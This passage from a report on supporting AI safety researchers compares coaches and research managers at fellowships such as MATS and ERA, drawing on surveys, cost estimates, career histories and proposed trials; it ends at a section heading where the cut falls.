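Barnett's clients liked that he already understood effective altruism. Some people had complained to him that earlier coaches and therapists took a long time to catch up or never understood them. Jennings, a trustee of the Mental Health Navigator, also thinks a coach who understands these values is more useful for some career questions. She bases this on conversations with a few people and on unprompted comments from survey respondents.

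Bye's view is more moderate. She can discuss a client's fears about AI and won't automatically tell an ambitious person to work less. In most other respects, she expects a coach's style and expertise to matter more than community membership.

A coach can know the community without knowing the research. Bye trained in psychology, Barnett helped to run a charity, and Tury managed software teams. Any of them could help a lead prepare to tell someone that their work isn't good enough. But Bye also helps clients decide which papers to work on, and she thinks coaching could do the most harm by changing people's priorities. Choosing papers needs someone with research taste, though a coach may help a lead notice that they have been avoiding the decision.

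For a new lead, a coach's experience of managing technical people probably matters more than familiarity with AI safety, which the lead can explain in an hour or so. A coach who shares all the lead's beliefs may also fail to question them. If a lead says the work is too urgent for anyone to take a holiday, an outsider is more likely to ask whether that's true.

### Confidentiality in a small community

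Leads need to be able to talk freely about their boss, their staff and their doubts. Barnett found that clients were visibly relieved to tell him things they couldn't tell anyone involved. Bye promises not to reveal what clients say or even that they are clients, except in cases such as legal requirements or imminent harm.

These promises are harder to keep in a field with so few employers. In 2019, half of Bye's clients worked at seven organizations. A coach in that position could easily coach both a lead and someone on the lead's team, and would have to keep what each said out of the other's sessions. Barnett says that coaching several people on one team carries risks, but that he has so far avoided problems by handling it carefully.

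Knowledge of the community makes this harder still. When a client doesn't know what funders want, Barnett sometimes tells them, drawing partly on impressions from other leaders, who may also be his clients. He also discusses difficult cases with his own coaches, leaving out the names. That would be enough in a large industry, but in AI safety a description like "the lead who took over an interpretability team last spring" might identify someone immediately.

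MATS had a more serious version of this problem because mentors help decide whether fellows can stay in the programme, and may also advise grantmakers. Fellows therefore had a reason to hide their difficulties. MATS kept its coaches separate from everyone who evaluated fellows, including mentors, so coaches didn't know what mentors wanted and mentors didn't hear what was holding fellows up. As MATS moved its coaches towards research management, it planned to let them summarize the next group's progress for mentors if the fellows agreed. However, fellows may find it hard to refuse when their mentors will have a say in their future.

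If an employer is paying for the coaching, the lead and the employer should agree in advance on what the employer will be told, which could be as little as the number of sessions held. The lead may also want to ask whether the coach works with anyone else on the team or with a funder. If the lead's main problem is their own boss, a coach from outside the AI safety community is probably safer.

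## Research managers in AI safety fellowships

A research manager in a fellowship talks to both the fellow and the mentor who supervises the research, and can tell each what the other hasn't mentioned. A coach hears only the client's side of a problem. In probably the most detailed survey of this support, the median fellow and the median mentor at MATS each estimated that they got 10% more done because of their research manager. Nobody has compared these fellows and mentors with similar people who had no research manager, so the true gain could be much larger or close to nothing.

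### One week, from check-in to report

Suppose Priya is in the fourth week of a ten-week fellowship. She wants to know whether a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity can detect when the model is lying. Karl, her mentor, chose the topic with her and meets her for an hour every Thursday. Jo, her research manager, meets her for half an hour every Tuesday.

Jo starts by asking how Priya is and how last week's goals went. Priya finished two of the three, but not the third, which was to repeat the test on a second model. She had expected this to take a day because she thought a software library already contained the code she needed. It didn't, and she has spent three days writing her own. ERA, which runs a similar fellowship in Cambridge, England, gives this mistake as an example of why its research managers discuss the coming week's goals at every meeting.

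Jo then asks what Priya would conclude if the second model gave the same result. Priya admits it wouldn't prove much, because she hasn't checked whether a simpler method works just as well on the first model. They agree that she will run that check by Thursday and leave the second model for later. Jo doesn't know which simpler method to use. *About my Job*, by a former MATS research manager, reports that questions about priorities and uncertainties often helped fellows even when the manager lacked a deep technical understanding of their work.

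They spend the last ten minutes preparing for Thursday. Priya tends to use up her hour with Karl describing everything she has done, so Jo asks which decisions she needs from him. Priya settles on two: whether her examples of lying are realistic, and whether she should aim for a workshop paper in six weeks.

After the meeting, Jo spends about an hour on follow-up. She arranges more computing time, comments on the research plan that Priya has to submit soon, and sends Karl a short note about the lost days and the two questions. Priya also said she finds it hard to disagree with Karl in front of his other fellows, and Jo asks her permission before passing that on. Jo does not tell Karl that Priya has been sleeping badly since her father fell ill.

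On Thursday, Karl has read the note and starts with the examples of lying. He also offers to meet with Priya alone. In winter 2023–24, a real mentor at MATS switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on what the fellows thought.

The half-hour meeting and the hour of follow-up match a typical week in *About my Job*, although the follow-up takes much longer when a fellow has a draft paper to review. Priya gets about an hour and a half of Jo's time each week. MATS fellows that winter reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, so a research manager can give a fellow nearly as much time as the mentor does.

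### The pilot with Ethan Perez

The coaches in MATS's optional Scholar Support service rarely met the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different coaches, so nobody was well placed to notice if both were having the same problem.

In autumn 2023 a MATS staff member in London and Ethan Perez, one of the mentors, tried a different arrangement with Perez's fellows, who were continuing their projects after the main programme. The meetings became compulsory and dealt more directly with the research. Every week, the staff member asked each fellow four things:

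- how the project was going
- what the main bottlenecks were
- how much computing power they were using and needed
- whether they had any feedback for Perez

The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez said that these reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and that he wished the reports had started sooner. MATS then made research management its main form of support for the 63 fellows in its next programme, in winter 2023–24.

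This test involved one mentor, who had helped set it up. His praise is good evidence that a busy mentor can learn a lot from a short report. It doesn't show that the fellows' research improved, or that other mentors would read the reports as carefully.

Making the meetings compulsory helps fellows who don't want to be seen asking for help, because everyone has to attend. But it also takes time from people who don't need the meetings. One experienced researcher in the winter programme, who was working alone, said they didn't need a research manager to stay on track and that the meetings were mostly not a great use of time.

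The reports also made it riskier for fellows to speak openly. What they told a coach was unlikely to reach their mentor, but a research manager writes every week to the mentor, who helps decide whether the fellow can stay on. One mentor liked having a check on anything a fellow "doesn't say directly to me", which a fellow could reasonably worry about. MATS planned to ask for fellows' consent, and it employed a community manager whom they could see about conflicts and personal difficulties. But fellows still need to know from the first meeting what goes into the notes, and showing them each note before sending it would be a simple safeguard.

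An alignment lead could use the fourth question without hiring anyone, by having a colleague from another team ask the lead's staff every few weeks what the lead should do differently. The lead will then hear about problems that nobody would raise with them directly. On a team of two or three, though, the lead will usually be able to guess who said what.

### How five programmes use research managers

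At least four other fellowships have similar posts. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week programme in London, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) runs several a year in Massachusetts. GovAI's three-month fellowships, also in London, cover AI governance and policy, so its research managers mostly support a different kind of work. ERA covers both technical and governance research.

The number of fellows per research manager varies. ERA's *Join the Team*, a set of job advertisements from September 2025, allows for up to 15 fellows or projects per manager. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* gives 10 to 15, while its earlier advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, gives around 15. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an April 2026 listing for a part-time post in London, gives 8 to 14.

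MATS publishes the number of fellows supported only for whole teams. According to its *Senior Research Manager* (2026), a senior research manager starts with a team of three or four other research managers, and each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. If the smaller teams support the fewest fellows, each research manager supports about 7 to 16, or slightly fewer if the senior research manager also supports some.

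CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety* allots 70% of the job to research management and 30% to running the programme, but doesn't give a number of fellows per manager. CBAI planned to take up to 15 fellows in spring 2026 and had more than one research manager, so each probably had no more than seven or eight. Pivotal Research expected about 25 fellows in summer 2026 but doesn't say how many research managers would support them.

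| Programme | Fellows per research manager | Technical knowledge wanted | Duties besides regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Roughly 7–16, estimated from team sizes | Optional, but useful as a specialism | Notes for mentors, feedback on drafts, internal projects |
| ERA | Up to 15 | Strong background in AI safety | Assessing applications, matching fellows with mentors, helping to find projects, sometimes mentoring |
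| Pivotal | Not stated | Research expertise in the field preferred | Scoping projects, career planning |
| CBAI | Not stated, probably 8 or fewer | Substantial research or analysis of their own | Help with methods, data and debugging, reading groups, events |
| GovAI | 10–15 | Research experience preferred | Help with job searches, choosing fellows, recruiting supervisors, events |

ERA's account of its 2023 fellowship gives the clearest idea of how much time the work takes.

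| Task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 hour, plus 30 minutes of preparation |
| Feedback on text, emails or code | Up to 30 minutes a week, plus 1–2 hours after the fellowship |
| Discussing ideas and careers | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Chance conversations in the office | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Messages on Slack | Up to 30 minutes a week |
| Working out how the project would reduce risk | 1–3 hours of meetings and 1–2 hours of reading, mostly before the start |

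During the fellowship, this adds up to 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week for each fellow. A research manager with six fellows would need 9 to 27 hours. With 15 fellows, the range is 22.5 to 67.5 hours, so a full-time research manager could give all of them the minimum but would have to choose who gets more, and quiet fellows might miss out. ERA was surprised by how much time its research managers spent on chance conversations, which some fellows valued more than anything else their research manager did. A research manager who works remotely or has a full schedule will have few of these conversations.

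The programmes differ in how much research knowledge they expect research managers to have, partly because they choose projects differently. MATS picks its mentors first and lets them choose fellows for their own research, so an expert has usually shaped the project from the start. ERA accepted fellows before they had mentors. Its research managers had to improve each proposal and find a suitable mentor for it, which is hard to do well without knowing the field. CBAI's research managers help with experimental methods and data analysis, but the mentors and fellows decide what to study.

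Even within MATS, people disagree about how much technical knowledge a research manager needs. *About my Job* treats deep technical knowledge as inessential, as long as the research manager understands where a project fits in the field. Three current and former research managers wrote in a joint MATS post that friendliness and support aren't enough without a technical background. ERA's fellows were divided too. Some said their research manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, while others had little need for it. Most found their mentor considerably more useful on the details.

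These programmes didn't all adopt research managers independently. Tilman Räuker, who co-wrote ERA's account, was later a contact for applicants to similar posts at Pivotal Research. The spread of research managers shows that people who run fellowships like the idea, but it adds little evidence that it works.

### What MATS fellows and mentors reported

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS surveyed its fellows and mentors about research management. It asked them to compare what had happened with what would have happened without a research manager. Of the 63 fellows, 56 replied, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. The average and total suggest that about 15 mentors answered the question on money.

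| Estimated benefit over the programme | Fellows, mean | Fellows, median | Mentors, mean | Mentors, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra amount accomplished | 14% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours | 21 | 10 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Grant they would have valued equally | $1,711 | $1,000 | $5,900 | $3,000 |

The first two rows don't fit together well for fellows. MATS regarded the questions as much the same, but at 40 hours a week the research phase came to 400 hours, and 21 extra hours would be a gain of only about 5.5%:

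21 / (400 − 21) = 5.5%

Some of the difference could be real. When Jo persuaded Priya to put off the second model, Priya gained no working hours but used the ones she had better. Fellows may also count far fewer than 40 hours a week as productive, which would make 21 hours a larger share. Or they may have chosen round numbers that felt right.

The mentors' two answers are easier to reconcile. Fellows reported an average of three hours a week of contact with their mentor, and a typical mentor had about three fellows, which comes to about 90 hours over ten weeks. Saving 8.9 hours is about a tenth of that, so the mentors' 12% probably refers to their work for MATS rather than all their work that winter.

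MATS mentors and fellows were mostly satisfied with research management but didn't rank it among the best parts of the programme. Fellows gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to future fellows, compared with 9.2 for MATS as a whole. The median fellow described it as a small portion of the programme's value, while 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part. Mentors rated the support they got at 7.3, where 5 meant that time with the research manager was about as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. All the mentors who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, though one asked for a different person.

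The dollar figures allow a rough comparison with the cost. Fellows' valuations add up to about $96,000 and mentors' to $88,000, or roughly $3,300 for each fellow who replied. MATS advertised salaries of $130,000 to $180,000 for research managers in Berkeley in autumn 2026, so ten weeks at the midpoint costs about $30,000. A research manager would need to support about nine fellows for the stated benefits to cover the salary. This estimate compares 2024 valuations with 2026 pay and ignores research managers' other work. People also spend an imaginary grant more freely than their own money, as Bye's clients did.

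Nearly half of the total value came from the mentors, although there were far fewer of them. MATS suggests this is because mentors earn more or value their time more highly. The mentors' answers may matter more to an organization short of people who can supervise, because they describe what such people gained.

When MATS asked mentors which skills their research managers could develop, the main request was for more research experience. It came from 40% of the mentors who had a research manager, probably only about six people. MATS planned to make research experience a key factor in its next round of hiring, but by autumn 2026 it was only one of several kinds of experience that could qualify an applicant.

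MATS may have had good reasons to keep the role open to people without research experience. Someone who understands research well enough to improve another person's experiments could often be doing research or mentoring, and the field has too few mentors. Hiring five research managers with research experience to take notes and follow up on deadlines would be wasteful if they could each have supervised two or three fellows instead. The survey also didn't test whether fellows with more technical research managers got more done, though MATS could have compared them with other fellows.

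### Work that mentors could have done themselves

A research manager adds less if the mentor would otherwise have done the same work. MATS therefore asked fellows how much of the research manager's benefit their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend it. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and given them better support.

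The result is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the other 93% gained much. They would include any fellow who got very little from a research manager and would have got nothing extra from the mentor.

Mentors' answers to the same questions were a little less favourable to research managers. All the mentors thought they could have provided some of the value themselves. But 57% said they would probably not have found the time, while 36% said they probably would have and 7% said they almost certainly would have. So for 43% of these mentors, part of the research manager's work would probably have been done anyway, at the expense of the mentor's other work.

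Mentors also said that research managers did some things they would have struggled to do as well themselves. One mentor who was short of time was glad that the research manager knew what MATS expected in its reports, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. The same mentor said that the research manager's meetings brought out small doubts and dissatisfactions that might otherwise have been noticed much later or not at all. One fellow credited a research manager with resolving major problems within the group, which may be harder for a mentor who is part of those problems.

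MATS hopes that research managers will let each mentor take on more fellows, but the survey offers only limited support for this. Mentors gained an average of nine productive hours each, while a fellow needs 30 hours of a mentor's time, at three hours a week for ten weeks. The total gain of about 130 hours would be enough for about four more fellows, but it was spread over some 15 mentors. A mentor with eight fellows might save enough time to take on another, though a mentor with two probably wouldn't.

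Research managers seem to help most when mentors are less available. After the winter programme, 36 fellows continued their projects for about four months. MATS reported that research management helped more in this extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. ERA also found that a research manager's value depended on the mentor's availability. This matters more now because extensions make up about 60% of fellows' total time in the MATS programme, by MATS's (2026) estimate.

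The same pattern would probably hold for alignment team leads. A lead who sits with the team every day and reads everyone's code already knows most of what would be in a weekly report. The report would be more useful to someone who leads eight people but spends three days a week in meetings with the rest of the company. That lead's staff are likely to be more experienced than fellows, so they may need less help with planning but just as much help getting decisions.

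### Complaints and later feedback

Feedback on the extension, which ran from April to July 2024, showed that some fellows didn't know what to ask their research managers for, especially junior fellows who had rarely had a manager before. MATS concluded that its research managers should be more direct with these fellows, explain more clearly what they offer and make sure nobody is overlooked. It also found that fellows tended to concentrate on the next experiment, and that many would have benefited from planning backwards from a conference deadline.

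These conclusions rest on interviews and two surveys, one with 16 replies and the other, five months after the programme, with 18. MATS didn't publish new estimates of how much more the fellows had accomplished, so the winter figures remain the more detailed evidence. About 75% of the extension's fellows published their work in some form, but all of them had been offered a research manager, so that figure can't show how much the research managers contributed.

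A majority of ERA's 2023 fellows replied to its anonymous survey, and their feedback was positive overall, though ERA warns that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to reply. Some thought their research managers were too junior. One felt that their research manager wasn't very invested in the project, and one noticed that they and their research manager had different levels of ambition for their project. Fellows also asked for more unstructured time in the weekly meetings and more meetings that included the mentor, which would be easy changes to make.

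A fellow who finds the research manager too gentle is less likely to complain, because gentle meetings are pleasant. Satisfaction survey results would therefore probably not reveal a lack of early criticism, and may even be higher because of it.

### Daniel Filan's estimate

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, has tried to express the value of the job in terms of fellows. In the same joint post, he says that fellows on average estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done. He doesn't name the survey. If a research manager has about six fellows, then

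6 × 18% = 1.08

so the research manager adds about as much as one extra fellow would produce. Filan himself describes taking these numbers at face value as "plausible but not obvious".

With the 10% that the median fellow reported in winter 2023–24, the same research manager adds only 0.6 of a fellow:

6 × 10% = 0.6

The mean would give a higher total, but a few extreme answers can distort it, as in the coaching surveys. One fellow commented on Filan's post that their research manager had improved their productivity and prospects by more than 100%. Among 56 replies, a single answer of 100% raises the average by about 1.8 percentage points.

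The result also depends heavily on how many fellows the research manager has.

| Gain per fellow | 6 fellows | 10 fellows | 15 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, from the mean number of extra hours | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10%, the median in winter 2023–24 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 14%, the mean in winter 2023–24 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 18%, Filan's figure | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The right-hand columns are probably too high, because they assume that each of 15 fellows gains as much as each of six would. By ERA's figures, a research manager who spends 28 hours a week on fellows can give six fellows more than the maximum of 4.5 hours each, but 15 fellows less than two hours each. We don't know how quickly the benefit falls as the hours shrink. Programmes should give each research manager many fellows if most of the benefit comes from a fellow's first half-hour each week, but few if it comes from reading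 drafts closely and noticing that someone is unhappy.

Whether one extra fellow's worth of output is a good return depends on what the programme lacks. In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows received $30 an hour, or $12,000 for ten full weeks, less than half the cost of a research manager for the same period at 2026 salaries. MATS was short of money that winter and couldn't admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. If a fellow still cost less than a research manager after housing, offices and other expenses, spending the money on more fellows instead of research managers might have produced more research.

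But every additional fellow needs a mentor, and 95% of the mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. A research manager helps the existing fellows get more done without taking up mentors' time, and may even save some of it. Filan argues for the role on these grounds, since he sees good mentoring as a serious bottleneck in the field. His calculation also leaves out any benefit to the mentors.

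Some fellows' output is also worth far more than others', and MATS expects most of its impact to come from a small number of exceptional people. An 18% increase in overall output could therefore matter less than the calculation implies if research managers mainly help struggling fellows, or much more if they keep one exceptional fellow from working on the wrong question for ten weeks.

### Finding out how much research managers help

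These calculations can be no better than the estimates behind them, which fellows are poorly placed to make. Priya can't know how her ten weeks would have gone without Jo. She might have wasted another week on the second model, or Karl might have stopped her on Thursday. If she had also discussed the model with a friend at lunch, she could easily give Jo, Karl and the friend full credit for the same decision.

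Priya's estimate could be too high. She probably likes Jo, who has been kind to her during a hard month, and MATS runs both the service and the survey. In coaching trials, the measured effect was about half as large when other people rated the clients as when the clients rated themselves. Her estimate could also be too low, because if Jo's note led Karl to prepare a better answer, Priya may have noticed only that Karl was helpful.

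Comparing fellows who met with a research manager often to those who didn't wouldn't show whether research managers help. Fellows may book extra meetings because their project is in trouble, which would make research managers look harmful, or because they are unusually organized, which would make research managers look more helpful than they are.

A programme could learn more about how research managers help by giving every fellow one and randomly assigning fellows to meet theirs weekly or monthly. This might seem fairer than withholding all support from half of them. A third group could answer Perez's four questions in writing, and an AI system could turn the answers into a report for the mentor. In the goal-setting experiment by Schimpf and colleagues, written questions worked nearly as well as an AI coach, so it would be useful to know how much of a research manager's value comes from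 the questions alone.

MATS already collects one possible measure of results. In winter 2023–24, former fellows graded every fellow's research plan, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. Reviewers now assess fellows' work without knowing whose it is. But research managers help write the plans, so better grades might reflect the manager's editing rather than the fellow's research. It would be more convincing if independent experts judged the finished work six months or a year later.

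The trial would have to be large. If weekly meetings improved the quality of fellows' work by 0.3 standard deviations compared with monthly ones, researchers would need about 175 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Putting all of a mentor's fellows in the same group would make the mentor's weekly reports easier to organize, but it would require more fellows. GovAI takes 40 to 50 fellows in each cohort and would need about four years at two cohorts a year. Several fellowships working together could finish much sooner, and their research managers do similar enough work to make that realistic.

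## Whether a research-manager job prepares someone to lead a team

A research manager can hold as many one-to-one meetings in three months as the lead of a small team holds in a year. But the job gives much less practice at choosing projects, hiring people or taking responsibility for results. It therefore probably prepares someone better for line management than for directing research, and the few publicly known careers are consistent with that.

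### The argument for a three-month contract

In May 2026, a researcher who had been a research manager for six groups on MARS, a programme for people new to AI safety research, recommended doing the job for about three months. The advice is for technical researchers who have done some research but haven't yet found a full-time post. It compares supporting five research groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows, with spending the same three months as a fellow in one such group.

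The research manager sees how five mentors work, how their groups get along and what mistakes they make. A fellow would need more than a year to take part in that many projects. The research manager also practises setting priorities, dividing up work, maintaining morale and getting results published. If they meet each of the 15 to 20 fellows every week for 12 weeks, they hold 180 to 240 one-to-one meetings. A lead who meets weekly with each of four people needs about a year to hold that many.

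The researcher acknowledged that the comparison is deliberately one-sided, to point out advantages that people overlook, and that it leaves out internships and independent research. The researcher also noted that research managers make no progress on their own agenda, may lose momentum on projects they had started, and can find managing others draining. In the researcher's view, people who don't yet have a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference should probably get one first.

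Research managers also learn less about choosing projects from watching five groups than it seems, because the mentor and fellows have often settled on a topic before the research manager gets involved. A manager can learn more by writing down in the second week which projects they expect to work and why, then checking those predictions in the last week. Even then, three months is often too short to tell whether an idea was good.

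The other main advantage is the contacts. A research manager gets to know five mentors who may later hire or recommend them, and AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations. But employers told MATS they wanted mentors' references to cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. A mentor can say a lot about how a research manager communicates but probably very little about their research taste. The same employers expected to need more people who facilitate research and manage projects across organizations, and the contacts may help more with those jobs.

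Three months is a quarter of a researcher-year. Suppose the research manager later leads eight people for two years. To make up for the lost research, the experience would have to raise the team's output by

0.25 / (8 × 2) = 1.6%

If only one in four people who take such a contract ever leads a team, each of those leads has to get about 6% more from their team, which is roughly the value of being one standard deviation better as a manager. That is a large improvement to expect from three months. But this calculation leaves out the research manager's effect on the fellows. By the earlier estimates, a research manager with ten fellows adds about as much as an extra fellow would, so the field may lose nothing. The main drawback is that the research manager publishes less of their own work.

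A part-time post would reduce that drawback. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, a listing from spring 2026, offers part-time work on five to eight projects, from scoping to final output. A MATS research manager also suggests trying the work alongside a full-time job by mentoring for Algoverse, a research programme that trains its mentors and doesn't expect them to be technical experts.

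Some contracts lead away from research. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS fellowship, advertised a research-manager contract of about three months in Cape Town as a trial for full-time employment there. That suits someone who wants to change careers, but a researcher who plans to return to research should ask what happens when the contract ends.

### Practice at each of a lead's tasks

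The table compares the practice that research managers get with that of senior research managers and mentors.

| A lead's task | Research manager | Senior research manager | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one-to-one meetings | Every week, with many fellows | Every week, with research managers | Usually every week, about the research |
| Planning and keeping to schedule | Often | Often, across several managers' fellows | Sometimes |
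| Giving feedback | Often, on plans and drafts | Also on staff's performance | Often, on the research itself |
| Handling conflict | Sometimes | More often, because research managers bring them hard cases | Sometimes |
| Delegating | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Choosing projects | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Hiring | Helps choose fellows in some programmes | Helps hire research managers | Chooses fellows in some programmes |
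| Deciding whether someone stays | Rarely | Helps with performance management | Advises on whether fellows continue |
| Answering for results | For the support that fellows get | For a team's milestones and feedback scores | For the research direction |

The biggest gap is in choosing projects. Jo, the research manager in the earlier example, could persuade Priya to put off testing a second model, but couldn't have told her to study something else. 80,000 Hours points out that people often don't need to be great researchers to be great research managers. This makes the posts easier to fill, but it also means that someone can do the job well for years without developing research taste. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes reports finding more scope for research supervision during the MATS extension. A research manager who wants to practise supervising research could ask to work on an extension.

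A less obvious gap is that research managers don't practice delegating, because the experiments belong to the fellows from the start. Ruth, the lead who kept rerunning Tom's experiments, could have been an excellent research manager and still had the same trouble delegating when she became responsible for a team's results.

Skill at giving feedback carries over better, though feedback changes when the person giving it also decides on pay and promotion. A fellow can ignore a research manager's doubts about a plan, so research managers get good practice at persuading people, which leads need too. But that doesn't prepare them to tell a colleague that they won't be promoted. Research managers also don't usually decide who leaves. In winter 2023–24, MATS's executives decided which fellows could continue, based on mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans and whether the fellow had outside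 funding.

Research managers' role in hiring varies by programme. GovAI's research managers in Britain share responsibility for selecting fellows. GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes the same duty in Washington, where each research manager also single-handedly supports about ten fellows. They get practice at judging candidates, but a poor choice affects the programme for only a few months, whereas a team lead may work with a bad hire for years.

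Research managers also learn to "manage up", which means working well with the people above them. A staff member wrote in a discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) that this was a main subject of MATS's training for research managers. A lead at a large company needs the same skill to get computing power, staff and time from busy executives.

### Managing other research managers

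A senior research manager's job is closer to a team lead's, because it includes responsibility for staff. In March 2026, MATS advertised for senior research managers who would meet weekly with their research managers, help with hiring and performance management, and tell the research director about projects at risk. They would also be accountable for their team's feedback from fellows and mentors and for the share of milestones that fellows completed, and would present these figures after each programme.

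When Holmes became a senior research manager at MATS's London office, he took over questions that his research managers couldn't settle, helped hire and train new managers, and supported half as many fellows as before. Direct work with fellows and mentors fell to less than half his time. He often found the internal projects that replaced it less rewarding, and felt somewhat conflicted about the change. Researchers who become team leads face a similar loss when meetings replace experiments.

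However, he managed research managers, and MATS's three figures measure satisfaction and progress more than the quality of research. A team could score well on all three while its fellows worked on the wrong questions, which would be a failure for a research lead.

The post is also hard for a researcher to get directly, because MATS asked for at least three years of management experience. Promotion from within may be more realistic. In its October 2026 advertisement, MATS says some research managers have gone on to lead their own teams of research managers. It also says some have co-authored papers they supported, so a research manager's publication record need not stop completely.

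### Where research managers have gone next

Holmes has probably come closest to managing an alignment team by this route. He worked in finance for ten years as a technical product manager, eventually leading a team of product managers, and joined MATS in January 2025. He then moved to the UK AI Security Institute as a research manager on its alignment team. Judging by the institute's earlier advertisement for such a post, he line-manages researchers while someone else sets their research direction.

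But Holmes could already manage people when he arrived at MATS. While he was trying to enter AI safety, he applied for ten things without getting an interview. MATS probably gave him knowledge of the research and a reputation among the people who do it. His career is good evidence that the job can prepare an experienced manager to lead alignment researchers, but not much evidence about whether it can teach a researcher to manage.

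Other people at MATS also arrived with plenty of experience. Cory, the chief of staff and a former research manager, had spent a decade at Uber building and leading science and research teams. Keivan Navaie, a senior research manager, is also a professor of AI at Lancaster University (MATS, *Keivan Navaie*). Both could probably have led a research team without working at MATS.

Henry Sleight is the closest example of someone who moved on to overseeing research. He led MATS's 30-person programme in London and now manages the Anthropic Fellows Program at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. He writes in *Hi, I'm Henry!* that he supervises more than 15 projects at once. A 40-hour week would leave him less than three hours for each, so other people probably make many of the research decisions.

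Sleight has also done research himself. ML Anthology's page *Sleight, Henry* lists 17 publications, and the 2026 entries all have co-authors. According to Constellation, he was a research fellow there under Ethan Perez, the mentor who helped pilot research management at MATS. It's impossible to tell how much of his progress came from managing a programme and how much from working on papers with senior researchers.

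The researcher who recommended the three-month contract has not yet become a lead either. After managing the six groups, they became a PIBBSS fellow, and in May 2026 they were considering a permanent move into research management. None of these people went from research to working briefly as a research manager and then to leading an alignment team. Others may have done so, but MATS made research management its main form of support only in January 2024, so there has been little time for anyone to follow that path.

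Many research managers may not want to lead research. One at MATS wrote after six months that he doesn't enjoy research or find software engineering satisfying, but likes helping, teaching and coaching people. He thinks research management is a good long-term career, and that wanting to help others matters more in it than wanting to do research. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, did a PhD in AI and decided against a research career, but had enjoyed being around researchers.

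If most research managers feel this way, few will become research leads, however much the job teaches them. Some would suit the team manager role at Anthropic, where a technical lead looks after the science. For a researcher who is unsure about leading, three months as a research manager is a fairly low-commitment way to find out whether they like dealing with other people's problems.

### Mentoring for the first time

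Mentors practise much of the work of leading a team that research managers don't do. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows and most often shape the project, and some assign the topic outright. They are therefore at least partly responsible if the project turns out to be a bad idea.

In winter 2023–24, 16 of MATS's 23 mentors were new to the programme. MATS asked mentors how much their mentoring had improved compared with a winter in which they hadn't mentored, and the average answer was 18%. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that one mentor thought the programme had brought forward their progress as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take on two or three interns that summer, when they might otherwise have had the confidence for only one or two.

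An organization short of leads hopes for this kind of time saving. But the mentor was estimating only how soon they would supervise more people, and confidence is a poor guide to how well they would do it, as it was in the Essex experiment.

Mentoring takes time from research too. About three-quarters of the mentors would otherwise have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. Far fewer mentors said that mentoring had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS thinks this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks. Learning to set realistic expectations is useful for a future lead, and mistakes do less harm with two fellows than with eight employees.

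MATS looks for mentors with a promising research agenda, and considers their experience and what trusted experts think of them. It leaves room for beginners, because a first fellow for a new mentor may be worth more than an eighth fellow for an experienced one. A researcher with their own agenda would probably learn more about leading from mentoring two fellows than from being a research manager for ten. Someone without an agenda may find the research-manager contract easier to get.

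### Self-reports and selection

It isn't clear what an 18% improvement in mentoring means. A mentor might give that answer because she feels she has gone from 5 out of 10 to 5.9, or because she thinks she now handles a few more situations well. Nobody can convert the figure into an effect size without knowing how much mentors differ. As in the coaching surveys, one or two very high answers may also have raised the average.

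Some mentors said they would have mentored for another programme that winter instead, so they would have had much of the same practice anyway.

*National dissemination of an online research mentor training intervention* (2025) evaluated a University of Minnesota course with data from 1,124 users, who rated their skills higher after the course than they remembered them being before it. Having so many users makes the average rating precise but doesn't make self-ratings less biased, so the average can still be too high, as mentors' own ratings probably were in Pfund's trial.

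Fellows' opinions would be more informative. MATS already asks fellows to rate their mentors (the average that winter was 8.1 out of 10), so it could compare each new mentor's ratings from their first and second programmes. The comparison would have to allow for luck in the first ratings, which tends not to last, as with Lazear's promoted workers.

The main difficulty in judging whether a research-manager job prepares someone to lead a team is selection. MATS hires people who already have relevant experience, so its former research managers would probably make better leads than the average researcher even if the job had taught them nothing. Applicants who nearly got the job would be a fairer comparison. Fellowships could choose by lot among equally good finalists for research-manager contracts, then check three years later which finalists lead teams and what those teams think of them.

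Suppose that 40% of those who got a contract had become leads, compared with 20% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, the fellowships would need about 80 people in each group, and hiring that many would take years. Until then, an organization considering a former research manager as a lead can ask that person's old fellows what happened when a project went badly. It can also have the candidate choose between two real project proposals and explain the choice, since their old job may never have required this.

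## How AI labs and institutes develop their own managers

Most new leads learn the job after they get it, so their employer's support matters. Google is the best-documented case in the technology industry. Its managers' ratings rose after it introduced feedback surveys and courses, but nobody has shown that the courses caused the rise. AI labs and institutes have recently been hiring people to train their managers. Several also split the lead's job between a researcher who sets the direction and a manager who looks after people and planning.

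### Project Oxygen

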